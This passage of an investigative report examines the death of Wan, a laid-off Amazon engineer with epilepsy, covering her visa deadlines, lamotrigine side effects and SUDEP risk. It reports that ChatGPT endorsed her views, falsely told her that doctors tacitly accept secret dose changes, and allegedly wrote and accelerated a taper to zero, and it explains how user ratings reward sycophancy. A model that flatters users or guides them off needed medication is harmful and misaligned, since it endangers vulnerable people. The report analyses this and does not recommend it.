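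Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 5% of conversations about health and wellness had a moderate or severe case of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The risk was higher when users were vulnerable, attached to the chatbot, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. The researchers counted social isolation and major life changes as signs of vulnerability, so Wan would very probably have counted as vulnerable.

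Sharma and colleagues point out that asking a chatbot for guidance, like deferring to a doctor, isn't harmful in itself. Harm depends on whether the user ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values. Wan did value a clear mind, and she herself wanted fewer side effects. The clearer problem in the antidepressant episode is that ChatGPT gave her the false belief that doctors tacitly accept patients secretly changing their doses. In Claude's conversations too, the most common way of distorting beliefs was endorsing what the user already thought, and users often asked for the endorsement and built on it.

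Software classified the conversations, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a fairly loose test, because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could spot a bad answer about a medicine but couldn't follow someone who returned to the same question over several weeks.

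In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of misleading users or deciding things for them got a higher share of approving ratings than usual. Users liked these conversations, at least when they rated them, which helps explain why a company might build this behavior into a model by accident.

### How approval can reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ratings like these can shape a model. OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text and tunes it on examples of good answers. It then gives the model prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it.

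When someone asks a chatbot about a plan they already like, they will often give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it, and may give a thumbs-down to one that finds a serious fault, even if the fault is real. If approval counts for enough in the score, repeated training makes praise more likely, whether or not anyone intended the model to flatter users. Users rate an answer within seconds, but the plan may not fail for weeks, so the score doesn't reflect the failure.

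In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changing how the model used memory and recent data. The company's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

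The update reached all users by 25 April. It made GPT-4o flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It also admitted that its pre-release checks didn't yet include its research on emotional reliance. That admission is useful to plaintiffs who argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o inadequately.

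The withdrawn update can't have produced the replies that matter most in Wan's case, because she asked about her new antidepressant in May 2025 and about reducing lamotrigine in January 2026, both after the rollback. Her parents' argument has to rest on the ordinary GPT-4o. That version may well have had a milder form of the same fault, since OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect, and Wan had given ChatGPT years of personal detail. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company still needed to improve, and Wan's conversations could last for hours.

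*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how an AI model's agreement affects users. Participants considered a conflict with someone else and got a reply from the model. Agreeable replies lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.43 points on the rating scale. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like way. The table shows the estimated change in other ratings, compared with a model that was neither agreeable nor human-like.

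| Rating | Agreeable only | Human-like only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is in the right | +2.12 | +0.29 | +2.30 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.76 | +0.38 | +0.60 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.62 | +0.32 | +0.55 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.44 | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.55 | +0.44 | +0.45 |

When the chatbot agreed with people, they became much surer of themselves and somewhat more willing to use it again. A human-like manner had weaker effects, and only its effect on moral trust was statistically significant. Combining the two didn't increase trust more than agreement alone did. These results slightly weaken the argument of the lawyers in the coordinated cases, who blame ChatGPT's human-like manner as well as its flattery. But the experiment measured immediate reactions, and the steering trials suggest that a relationship-seeking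 manner has more effect over several weeks.

A patient who feels more certain that she is right has less reason to reopen a disagreement with her doctor. Agreement from ChatGPT could have had this effect on Wan, especially since she already doubted that her doctors gave enough weight to side effects. But the experiments dealt with personal conflicts, and people may be more cautious about a reply on a drug they take every day.

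## The layoff and the work-visa deadline

In late October 2025, a month after Wan's busiest month on ChatGPT, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. It was the company's largest round of layoffs since it cut about 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Wan learned in November that she was among those laid off. According to 新周刊, she received the notice on her 31st birthday, and her employment was to end on 11 February 2026. As a foreign engineer, she stood to lose not only her salary but also her right to live in the United States and a green card application that she had waited more than three years to file.

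### Notice from Amazon

Amazon gave most of the affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Wan's dates fit these terms, since 11 February is 90 days after 13 November. An internal transfer would have been her easiest option, because staying with the same employer would have let her keep the same permission to work. But while she was looking, Amazon, the company most likely to hire her, announced about 16,000 more cuts in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Slashes More White-Collar Roles in Stores and HR Before Holidays* (2026) puts the total for the two rounds at about 30,000 roles.

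She was almost certainly on leave when the notice came, since no account mentions a return to work after March 2025. 新周刊 reports that when she last worked there she was an L4 engineer, the grade at which Amazon usually hires new graduates. She had worked on the system that recommends books to customers, but illness had kept her off work for about half her time at the company. A recruiter would have seen two long gaps on her résumé and an entry-level grade after six years, and she would have had to decide how much to explain.

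American employers can lay off people on medical leave if they would have cut the job anyway, but they can't choose someone because of an illness. Amazon isn't a defendant in the parents' suit, and the published accounts don't suggest that Wan's leave influenced the decision to lay her off.

### A visa tied to one employer

None of the published accounts names Wan's visa, but the most likely by far is the H-1B, which lets an American employer hire a foreign professional for a job that normally requires a degree. Foreign graduates in computing can usually work for up to three years on their student status, which for someone who graduated in 2019 would have run out around 2022. After that, most Chinese software engineers need an H-1B. The rest of this section assumes that Wan had one. If she held some other status, for example through a spouse, the deadline could have been quite different,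 but no published account suggests that she did.

The employer applies for an H-1B by petitioning US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides most immigration applications made inside the country. The permission covers work for that employer only. A worker on medical leave generally keeps H-1B status while the employment relationship continues, which explains how Wan could live in Seattle for years while too ill to work much.

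After the job ends, federal rules give the worker a grace period of up to 60 consecutive days, or until their current permission to stay expires if that comes sooner. The worker may stay in the country during this time but may not work, and the government can shorten the period at its discretion. Before it ends, the worker has to leave, find an employer who will file a new H-1B petition, or apply for another status, such as student or visitor. Applying for visitor status can let the worker stay some months longer, but not work.

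A new employer must first send the Department of Labor a statement promising, among other things, to pay at least the going wage for the job in that area. The department normally takes about seven working days to certify it, and the employer then files a petition with USCIS. A worker who already holds an H-1B doesn't have to go through the annual lottery again and can start the new job once USCIS receives the petition, without waiting for a decision.

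### Two deadlines, two months apart

The rules give the following dates, taking 11 February as Wan's last day of employment.

| Date | What it meant for her |
|---|---|
| About 13 November 2025 | Amazon gives notice, if it allowed the standard 90 days |
| 11 February 2026 | Her employment ends, and with it the chance of an internal transfer |
| 12 February 2026 | First day of the grace period, with no right to work |
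| About 1 April 2026 | Latest sensible date for a new employer to begin the first filing |
| 12 April 2026 | Sixtieth and last day of the grace period |

Some accounts say only that the job was to end in mid-February. If it had ended on the 15th, the 60 days would have run to 16 April.

By this count, she had 150 days from the notice, or about five months, to find an employer. Press accounts put it at three months. A summary carried by 凤凰网 says she had to find work by mid-February to stay in the United States, and 新周刊 also treats losing the job as losing the right to remain. Both seem to confuse the end of her job with the end of her permission to stay.

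Wan had much more reason to rush in January if she made the same mistake and believed she had to leave the country in mid-February than if she knew she had until April. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether she knew about the grace period. The chat logs might show this, since she asked ChatGPT about so much else. If the chatbot told her that February was the limit, that would be another serious error.

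She may also have had good reasons not to count on having until April. USCIS usually treats the last day of pay as the end of employment, which is hard to apply to someone who has been on leave for eight months and may have been living on disability benefits. Her permission might also have had its own, earlier expiry date. A careful lawyer could well have told her to aim for February and treat the 60 days as a reserve. Even on the most generous count, an offer in late March would have left her little time.

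Wan sent her last message to ChatGPT late on 11 February, the day her employment was due to end, and died around the first day of the grace period.

### The green card

A green card would have freed her from the visa deadline, because holders can lose a job without losing the right to stay. According to Cara, she had petitioned for one in 2022.

An engineer's usual route to a green card begins with the employer, which has to advertise the job and show the Department of Labor that it couldn't find a qualified and willing American worker. The employer then petitions USCIS to classify the worker as an immigrant. The petition is for a specific job, and in most cases the employer files it, although people say that the worker "petitioned".

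The United States issues about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children, and in general no country's citizens may receive more than 7% of the total. Far more people from China and India apply than the limit allows, so they have to wait in a queue. The date the employer applied for the labor certification normally sets a worker's place in the queue, and it can be months before the petition. Each month the State Department publishes two sets of cut-off dates, one that determines who may file their final application and a stricter one that determines whose application the government may approve.

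In October 2025, the filing cut-off for Chinese citizens in the main categories for professionals jumped to about the end of 2021. Wan became able to file that month, according to 新周刊, about three and a half years after her petition. These dates are consistent if Amazon had started the process in late 2021. But the stricter cut-off for approval was still in the spring of 2021, so her green card was probably some way off, possibly more than a year. Cara says her application was "finally ready for evaluation", which makes approval sound closer than it was, because she had only become able to file.

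The applicant submits the final application with a medical report from an approved doctor and, in a case like hers, the employer's confirmation that the job is still on offer. The doctor checks vaccinations and looks for certain infectious diseases, drug addiction, and physical or mental disorders linked to harmful behavior. Epilepsy doesn't disqualify an applicant. But officers can consider an applicant's health when they judge whether she is likely to depend on public benefits, so someone with a long record of disability leave had some reason to be nervous.

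After filing the application, the applicant can generally stay in the US until USCIS decides it, even if her work visa lapses, and can apply for a work permit that isn't tied to any employer. Once the application has been pending for 180 days, she can usually move to a new employer in the same or a similar occupation without having to abandon it.

The layoff notice came at a bad time, about a month after Wan became eligible to file, when, according to 新周刊, her immigration lawyer had not started the paperwork. If she had filed on 15 October, she could have stayed in Seattle after Amazon let her go. Once the 180 days ended on 13 April 2026, she could have continued her application with a similar job at another company. A delay of that length is normal, since gathering the documents and booking the medical exam can take several weeks. Nobody has reported that the lawyer or Amazon was at fault.

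She apparently never filed her application. The manager who should have signed the employer's letter had long since stopped answering her emails, and in the last weeks of her life she was asking acquaintances whether another company could provide one, which people rarely do after filing. 新周刊, citing the Times, quotes her as saying that she needed only one company to write a letter of intent to employ her.

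It isn't clear that such a letter would have worked. Amazon's petition was for a job at Amazon, and an applicant can normally switch to another employer only after the application has been pending for 180 days. A new company would ordinarily have had to test the labor market and then file its own petition, and in 2025 the labor-market test alone took well over a year. Wan's lawyer may have seen a way around this that the accounts don't describe. Under the ordinary reading of the rules, though, the letter she was relying on so heavily couldn't have rescued the application by itself. She urgently needed a company willing to file an H-1B petition, which would have kept her in the country while the rest of the process started over.

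### What she stood to lose

She probably wouldn't have lost her place in the queue. A worker generally keeps the original date if the employer withdraws the petition more than 180 days after USCIS approves it. The accounts don't say outright that USCIS had approved hers, but after three and a half years it very likely had. A new employer's petition could then have used the old date, so she could have filed again without waiting several more years. She could have done this from China if an American company had been willing to sponsor her.

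Under the rules in force when Wan was laid off, a worker with an approved petition who was still waiting for a green card to become available could also apply for a one-year work permit in "compelling circumstances". USCIS gave serious illness as an example. Wan might have qualified, but the agency could have refused, and using the permit would have meant giving up her H-1B status. No published account mentions anyone suggesting it to her.

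Leaving would have meant giving up her specialist in Seattle as well as her career. Doctors in China also prescribe lamotrigine, so she could have kept taking it, but she would have had to start again with a new neurologist. Staying without a job also put her medical care at risk, because large American employers usually provide their workers' health insurance. People who lose a job can normally keep the cover for up to 18 months if they pay the whole premium, which is often several hundred dollars a month.

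Her illness also put her in a bind that the immigration rules made worse. According to ИноСМИ, her doctors had agreed in 2021 that she could no longer manage her job as an engineer, and her disability leave depended on that judgment. But a work visa and a green card both depended on an employer being willing to have her do the job full-time. While Amazon sponsored her visa, she didn't have to choose between her benefits and her right to stay. After February she could hardly keep both, because she had to be too ill to work for one and well enough to work for the other. That would explain why she began to treat recovering her speech and concentration as urgent, and why, as Cara reports, she feared the drug would affect the green card process as well as interviews.

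### The market she was entering

November to February is a slow time to look for work in any year, and this was a poor year for software engineers. In July 2025, the job site Indeed found that American technology postings were more than a third below their early 2020 level. Amazon alone had put thousands of people on the job market at once, many of them in and around Seattle, with recent experience that Wan didn't have.

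Employers also had reasons to hesitate to hire anyone who needed a visa. On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, and for several weeks companies and workers were unsure whom it covered. USCIS explained on 20 October that the payment applied mainly to workers outside the United States. It didn't apply to someone already in the country in valid status whose new employer asked to extend her stay.

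A company hiring Wan by 12 April therefore shouldn't have had to make the payment, but a company bringing her back on a new H-1B after she had missed that date and gone home would have. That made the deadline much more serious than a year earlier, when an engineer who ran out of time could return to China and keep applying, and the employer would pay several thousand dollars in fees. Some employers may also have turned away visa applicants because they didn't know about the October clarification, though this is hard to measure.

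Green card sponsorship was getting harder for a different reason. An employer that has laid off people in the same or a related occupation and area within the past six months must notify and consider the American workers among them before seeking a labor certification for a foreigner. Mass layoffs therefore slow new green card cases at the companies that employ the most engineers. The Justice Department also pursues employers that it believes favor their visa holders in this process. *OpenAI settles US claim it favoured visa workers* (Stan, 2026) reports one such case, which OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle. The settlement came six months after Wan's death and was unrelated to her, but it shows the kind of legal risk that a sponsoring company takes on.

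Most of the reporting on visa holders and layoffs comes from later in 2026, and it describes a worsening climate. IBTimes UK's *Laid-Off Meta Employee Gets 60 Days to Leave After 14 Years* (2026) describes Sridhar Vanka, who faced the same 60-day deadline when Meta laid him off after 14 years in the country. IBTimes UK's *Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that by August some foreign workers were voluntarily leaving Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for employers that seemed more stable, or to start businesses or move abroad. IBTimes UK's *'Low-Hire, Low-Fire Economy'* (2026) describes a labor market in which overall job losses stay modest but companies hire few new people. Slow hiring is bad for laid-off visa holders, who have a fixed number of days to find a new job.

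Amazon itself kept cutting jobs, but more slowly. The latest round affected fewer than 1,000 people, according to IBTimes' *Amazon's Job Cuts Continue* (2026). Before that round, in September, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Cut 30,000 Jobs But Now It Wants Laid-Off AI Workers Back* (2026) reported that the company was approaching former employees about jobs in AI, machine learning and cloud computing. Machine learning was Wan's field, but it is unclear whether Amazon would have approached an entry-grade engineer with her record of leave.

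The grace period may be abolished. Vava8's *美国又一科技巨头宣布:15万人部门暂停工签和绿卡担保* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language community site, reports that public comment has closed on a Trump administration proposal to end it for H-1B workers who lose their jobs. It also reports that IBM has stopped sponsoring visas and green cards for most posts in its largest division. The site is a weak source for both claims, but if the proposal takes effect, these workers will lose their right to stay as soon as they lose their jobs, which the press accounts of Wan's case assumed was already true.

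### Job loss, insecure status and health

Unemployed people have worse mental health than people with jobs. In *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined 237 cross-sectional studies and 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. Part of the gap exists because distressed people are more likely to lose jobs and slower to find new ones. But mental health also worsened when people lost work and improved when they found it, so unemployment itself very probably causes some of the harm.

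This problem of cause and effect is severe in Wan's case, because her illness had kept her from work long before Amazon dismissed her. The most useful studies look at people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their health, such as the closure of a whole workplace. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie's *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) used Swedish records to study all the workplaces that closed in 1987 and 1988. Men who lost their jobs had a 44% higher risk of death over the next four years, but women's overall risk didn't rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled among both sexes, though from a low level.

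Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found a larger effect in the United States in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). They followed long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, when their employers were shrinking. Death rates in the year after the job loss were 50% to 100% higher than expected, and 20 years later they were still 10% to 15% higher.

A woman of 31 in the United States has about a one in a thousand chance of dying in a given year, so even doubling that risk would add only one death per thousand. Wan's epilepsy already put her at much higher risk, and neither study shows how job loss affects people with a disease like hers. Many people with epilepsy say that stress brings on seizures, so a layoff could plausibly worsen their health directly, but most of the evidence is their own recollection. A plant closure also takes away people's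 daily routine and colleagues, whereas Wan had already lost those in March and the layoff took away the job she was hoping to go back to.

Research on immigration status mostly concerns people with far less protection than Wan had. The best of it uses Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a 2012 program that gave temporary work permits and protection from deportation to some people who had come to the US illegally as children. *Health consequences of the US Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) immigration programme* (2017), by Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues, compared eligible people with similar non-citizens who just missed the criteria, before and after the program began. It estimated that eligibility cut the likelihood of moderate or worse psychological distress by 38%.

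In *Protecting unauthorized immigrant mothers improves their children's mental health* (2017), Jens Hainmueller and colleagues used the program's birthday cut-off to compare Oregon mothers who were just young enough to qualify with mothers who were just too old. Among their children, who were American citizens, diagnoses of adjustment and anxiety disorders fell from 7.8% to 3.3% if the mother qualified. Which side of the cut-off a mother fell on was close to random, so this is strong evidence that insecure status harms mental health in families that live with it.

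It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to a software engineer. The people in these studies gained security after years without it, while Wan was about to lose a legal status she had held for years. She presumably had savings, and she could go home to her parents without fear of arrest. But the people in the studies could go on living much as before if nothing changed, whereas she faced a deadline. There is much less research of this quality on professionals with employer-tied visas, and it would be hard to do well because companies don't choose at random whom to lay off.

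Based on the studies, the layoff and the deadline together probably worsened Wan's state of mind, though the studies can't show by how much. She was already depressed at least seven months before Amazon's notice arrived.

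## The epilepsy drug and the fear of job interviews

Any employer that could sponsor Wan's visa would have wanted to interview her first, in English, her third language. According to 新周刊, engineers applying to large technology companies often go through three or four rounds of interviews, with hours of technical tests. They usually have to explain their reasoning aloud while solving programming problems, so an interviewer may think a candidate who takes a long time to find a word doesn't know the answer. Wan felt that lamotrigine slowed her speech and thinking, but it had cut her seizures to a few a month when other drugs had failed.

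### How the drug helped her

Nerve cells fire when sodium flows into them through channels, and in a seizure large groups of cells fire together in rapid bursts. Lamotrigine acts mainly on channels that have just been active and delays their recovery, so the cells can still fire at an ordinary pace but can't sustain the bursts as easily. The drug also reduces the release of glutamate, the main chemical that nerve cells use to excite one another.

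Having fewer seizures also mattered for the interviews. If Wan had four a month, spread evenly over her waking hours, her chance of having one during four hours of interviews would have been about 3%. At one a day, roughly her rate before lamotrigine helped, it would have been more than 20%. People are also often confused or slow to speak for some time after a seizure. But she might well have accepted a somewhat higher risk to get rid of a slowness she expected to affect every interview. She first asked ChatGPT for a modest change, lowering the dose by a quarter, according to *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026) from 中国侨网, a news service for Chinese people overseas.

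Lamotrigine would have been hard to replace. In *Treatment Outcomes in Patients With Newly Diagnosed Epilepsy Treated With Established and New Antiepileptic Drugs* (2018), Zhibin Chen and colleagues followed 1,795 patients in Glasgow. About half became seizure-free on their first drug, but only another 11.6% did on a second treatment and 4.4% on a third. Wan still had seizures on lamotrigine, but it had helped her a great deal after several treatments had failed, so her doctors had good reason to keep her on it.

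### Trials of language and thinking

Cara said lamotrigine sometimes affected Wan's language and word-finding. In trials, it has generally had milder effects of this kind than many other epilepsy drugs.

Kimford Meador and colleagues compared lamotrigine with carbamazepine, the drug Wan took as a teenager, in *Differential cognitive and behavioral effects of carbamazepine and lamotrigine* (2001). Twenty-five healthy adults took each drug for ten weeks, in random order and without knowing which one they were taking. They did better with lamotrigine on 19 of 40 measures of thinking and mood, and better with carbamazepine on none. Their results with lamotrigine were almost the same as with no drug.

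Lamotrigine contrasts even more strongly with topiramate, a drug known for causing word-finding trouble. In *Cognitive and behavioral effects of lamotrigine and topiramate in healthy volunteers* (2005), Meador and colleagues tested 47 people on 41 measures. Compared with taking no drug, people did worse on 36 measures while on topiramate. While on lamotrigine, they did worse on seven and better on four.

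David Blum and colleagues found the same pattern in 192 people with epilepsy, in *Cognitive effects of lamotrigine compared with topiramate in patients with epilepsy* (2006). Patients who added lamotrigine to their existing treatment did better than the topiramate group on tests that included producing words quickly. Six percent of the topiramate group dropped out because of problems with thinking, but nobody in the lamotrigine group did.

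Wan may still have been right about herself despite these averages. The healthy volunteers took less lamotrigine than she did, and none of the trials tested people on explaining computer code in a third language, where a small loss of speed might matter more. Lamotrigine's side effects also increase with its level in the blood. Lawrence Hirsch and colleagues studied 811 patients in *Correlating lamotrigine serum concentrations with tolerability in patients with epilepsy* (2004). About 7% of patients at the levels doctors usually see had side effects bad enough to require a change of dose, compared with more than half at the highest levels. Wan's doctors had been raising her dose for about a year before the layoff. If her complaints in the chat logs grew as the dose rose, that would be fairly good evidence that the drug contributed to the problems she described.

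### Other possible causes

Her trouble finding words was probably real, because other people noticed it. In ИноСМИ's translation, her parents didn't get annoyed when she paused for a long time on the phone to find the right word. The passage describes her life after she went on leave in 2021, so the problem may well have begun before she took lamotrigine.

Epilepsy itself can cause trouble finding words. During the call with her father in early February, Wan could hear his voice but struggled to make out the words, and then couldn't answer. A seizure like that very likely involves the brain's language areas. People whose seizures start in or near those areas often have some difficulty naming things between seizures.

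But seizures can't easily explain her trouble speaking Wu at school, because carbamazepine was preventing them at the time. Her short-term memory also got worse, according to 新周刊. To compensate, she made herself talk to people more and practiced remembering things by association. In 2021 her speech deteriorated as soon as she began a new drug, which the published accounts don't name. The timing points strongly to that drug as the cause.

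Depression also slows thought and speech, and it can make people judge their own minds harshly. In *Subjective perception of cognition is related to mood and not performance* (2009), Susan Marino and colleagues studied groups that included healthy volunteers and patients taking lamotrigine or topiramate. They found that people's ratings of their own thinking depended on their mood and had little to do with their test scores. Wan's depression and her late nights with ChatGPT could each have contributed.

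The published evidence doesn't show which of these was responsible, and Wan couldn't have told from how she felt. It would help most to know how well she spoke when she was taking no epilepsy drug. She went off the drugs at least twice before 2026, but nobody has reported whether her speech recovered. Specialists could have learned more by testing her language and memory, changing one thing at a time and testing her again. Epilepsy centers normally do these tests before surgery, so her file may hold results from an earlier year if UW Medicine got far enough in considering an operation.

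### Her complaint and her neurologist's answer

Wan told her father that her doctors didn't care how the side effects affected her life. Many patients with epilepsy have some grounds for this complaint. In *Systematic screening allows reduction of adverse antiepileptic drug effects* (2004), Frank Gilliam and colleagues gave patients a questionnaire about side effects and showed the answers to only some of their doctors. The doctors who saw the answers changed the treatment almost three times as often as those who didn't, and their patients' side effects eased. The other doctors had evidently been missing side effects they could have reduced.

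The published record of Wan's own care is more mixed. Her doctors tried several drugs, many of which gave her serious side effects, and recorded her trouble with words in detail. Poolos answered her message about the antidepressant and agreed to change it. But no account describes what he did about her speech problems on lamotrigine, or whether she told him that they were threatening her chances of finding work. She may have been right that doctors paid more attention to her seizures than to her speech, but she may also never have given Poolos a proper chance to help with her speech.

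Poolos told the Times that he would consider it medical malpractice to tell a patient to stop a drug that was plainly working. It would help the parents if he repeated this in court, because it is a strong statement about the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would do.

His view of a smaller dose is less clear. In 凤凰网's version, he would never have considered having her gradually stop the drug, while in 中国侨网's he wouldn't have considered even a reduction, which he called irrational. The English word "taper" can mean either, so one of the translations may have changed his meaning. If he was ruling out only complete withdrawal, Wan might have got a compromise by asking. If he was ruling out any reduction, she was right to expect a refusal, though he could still have suggested other ways to help her through the interviews.

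### What supervised help could have offered

A blood test would have been a simple first step. It shows whether the level of the drug in a patient's blood is unusually high for the dose, which makes side effects more likely and a small reduction easier to justify. According to 凤凰网科技, Wan's primary-care doctor ordered one at or after her appointment on 29 January, but Wan was already secretly cutting her dose and declined the test. It might well have revealed the cuts while there was still time to reverse them.

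A neurologist could also have reviewed the timing of her doses or tried a slow-release version, which avoids sharp peaks in the drug's blood level. Another option was to switch drugs. Doctors usually start the new drug before withdrawing the old one, so the patient always has some protection against seizures. But a switch can take months, and the new drug might have been worse for her speech.

Changing the interviews would have been quicker than changing the drug. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 workers to make reasonable adjustments for applicants with disabilities, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Wan could have asked for written questions, extra time, breaks or interviews spread over several days. An employer could have asked for evidence that she needed these, but generally couldn't have asked other questions about her health before offering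 her a job.

She had good reason to hesitate, since asking for adjustments would have meant revealing a disability. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Mason Ameri and colleagues sent employers more than 6,000 applications from fictional accountants. Applicants who disclosed a disability that wouldn't have affected the work got 26% fewer expressions of interest. Even with adjustments, she would still have had to explain technical ideas in English. Asking was still probably her best option, because it could have helped within weeks without changing her treatment. No published account mentions anyone suggesting it to her.

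### Earlier changes to her own medicine

Qun Wan told the Times that his daughter had changed her medicines because she disliked the side effects and felt that some of the drugs weren't helping at all. He understood that the drug she was taking in February was helping her.

Wan had already stopped taking two epilepsy drugs before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbot can't have given her the idea. The time she stopped at 17 is the closer parallel to 2026, because that drug was working. 新周刊 links the relapse that followed to the strain of communal life at a university far from her parents. If Wan made the same connection, she may have learned less from the relapse about the danger of stopping.

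She was also willing to take more medicine when she thought it would help, as she had at university. In January 2026, the interviews gave her a strong new reason to put thinking clearly first.

Many patients adjust their own treatment. Edward Faught and colleagues examined insurance records for 33,658 Americans with epilepsy in *Nonadherence to antiepileptic drugs and increased mortality* (2008). In about a quarter of the three-month periods they studied, patients hadn't collected enough medicine to take it as prescribed, and the death rate in those periods was more than three times as high as in the others. Some of these people may already have been sicker or poorer, so the missed medicine may not explain all the difference. But patients depart from their prescriptions often enough for any company offering advice about medicines to expect it.

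Wan's parents allege that the chatbot turned her wish to take less of the drug into a daily schedule ending at zero. Her history doesn't refute this, because nobody has reported a written plan of that kind in the earlier episodes.

### Why stopping is dangerous

People who stop taking an epilepsy drug can have seizures again, even after years without one. *Randomised study of antiepileptic drug withdrawal in patients in remission* (1991) reports a British Medical Research Council trial of 1,013 patients who had gone at least two years without a seizure. After two years, 78% of those who continued treatment were still free of seizures, compared with 59% of those who slowly stopped it. Wan was having seizures every month, so her chances of avoiding seizures were much worse than theirs.

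Returning seizures can cause falls, burns and drowning. They can also lead to status epilepticus, a seizure that doesn't stop by itself and needs emergency treatment. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) affects about 1.2 of every 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, according to a 2017 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and the American Epilepsy Society, but the risk varies widely.

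In *Clinical risk factors in SUDEP* (2020), Olafur Sveinsson and colleagues compared 255 people in Sweden who had died of SUDEP with 1,148 other people with epilepsy. Having a convulsive seizure in the past year raised the risk about 27-fold, while having only milder seizures did not clearly raise it. Living alone, as Wan apparently did, raised the risk fivefold, probably because nobody was there to turn the person over or call for help.

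The published accounts don't say how often Wan had convulsions, and most of the seizures they describe sound like lapses of awareness. But withdrawing a drug can turn milder seizures into convulsions. Hospitals sometimes reduce patients' drugs to record their seizures on video, and a few patients have died even with staff nearby. Philippe Ryvlin and colleagues collected 16 SUDEP deaths from hospital monitoring units in *Incidence and mechanisms of cardiorespiratory arrests in epilepsy monitoring units* (2013). In the cases with full recordings, the patient's breathing and heart failed within minutes of a convulsion. Most of the deaths happened at night, when supervision was weaker.

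The best evidence that an effective drug prevents SUDEP comes from another study by Ryvlin and colleagues, *Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy in patients given adjunctive antiepileptic treatment for refractory seizures* (2011). It combined 112 trials in which patients with persistent seizures added either a new drug or a placebo to their treatment. SUDEP killed 0.9 per 1,000 patients a year among those who added an effective dose, and 6.9 among those who added a placebo. After adjustment, the drugs cut the odds of SUDEP by an estimated 83%.

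If stopping a drug removes the protection that adding one gives, this figure implies that about 83% of SUDEP deaths among people who have stopped wouldn't have occurred at that time had they carried on. In the lawsuit, a civil jury would have to decide whether the taper more likely than not contributed to Wan's death, so anything clearly above 50% favors her parents. But the trials included only 20 SUDEP deaths in total, and the margin of error runs from 43% to 95%. *Pharmacologic treatment and SUDEP risk* (Sveinsson et al., 2020) reports that patients whose medical records mentioned not taking drugs as prescribed had 2.75 times the odds of SUDEP. The same reasoning gives about 64%.

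Neither study looked at people who had just come off a drug that was working, and both give group averages. They still make it more likely than not that Wan would have survived that week on her usual dose, but they leave real doubt.

### The speed of the taper

GSK, which sells lamotrigine as Lamictal, warns in the official US label that patients shouldn't stop taking it abruptly because stopping can bring on more seizures. It recommends reducing the dose in steps over a minimum period, unless a safety problem such as a serious rash requires a faster withdrawal. ChatGPT's 25-day schedule was longer than that minimum. Cara writes that the complaint describes the taper as rapid, and many neurologists would agree, since they often taper the drug over months. But the parents will find it hard to argue that the planned length alone violated the label's instructions.

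Wan may have stopped taking the drug earlier than scheduled. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions, according to WPXI. 新周刊 reports that the plan set 12 February as the date for stopping completely, but the transcripts cited by Cara show Wan taking none by the 10th.

The label's minimum taper is for patients whose doctors have already decided that they should stop, and it doesn't guarantee that stopping will be safe. Michael Tennison and colleagues compared a taper of several weeks with one of many months in *Discontinuing Antiepileptic Drugs in Children with Epilepsy* (1994) and found that seizures came back about equally often. The children had been free of seizures for years, so the result can't be applied directly to Wan, but it suggests that a slow taper doesn't replace the drug's effect.

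Wan's greater danger was that she stopped taking lamotrigine entirely, and the published accounts mention no replacement anti-seizure drug. No doctor was watching for her seizures to return. 新周刊 reports that while reducing the dose she had spells of confusion and briefly lost the ability to speak, which she had been trying to improve. A doctor who heard this would ordinarily have stopped the reduction and very likely raised the dose again.

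After stopping lamotrigine, Wan also needed prompt medical advice on how to restart it, and possibly another drug to protect her from seizures in the meantime. According to the label, a patient who has been off the drug long enough should restart at the initial dose and build up again, because starting too high can cause a life-threatening rash.

### The level in her blood

Both 凤凰网科技 and 中国侨网 attribute the postmortem lamotrigine reading, about a fifth of the lowest therapeutic level, to her parents' lawyers. It should be easy to check against the medical examiner's records.

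The low lamotrigine level strongly supports the chat logs on one point, that she had actually reduced the drug. In most adults who take no interacting medicines, the level falls by half in roughly a day, so a low but detectable level is about what one would expect soon after a taper.

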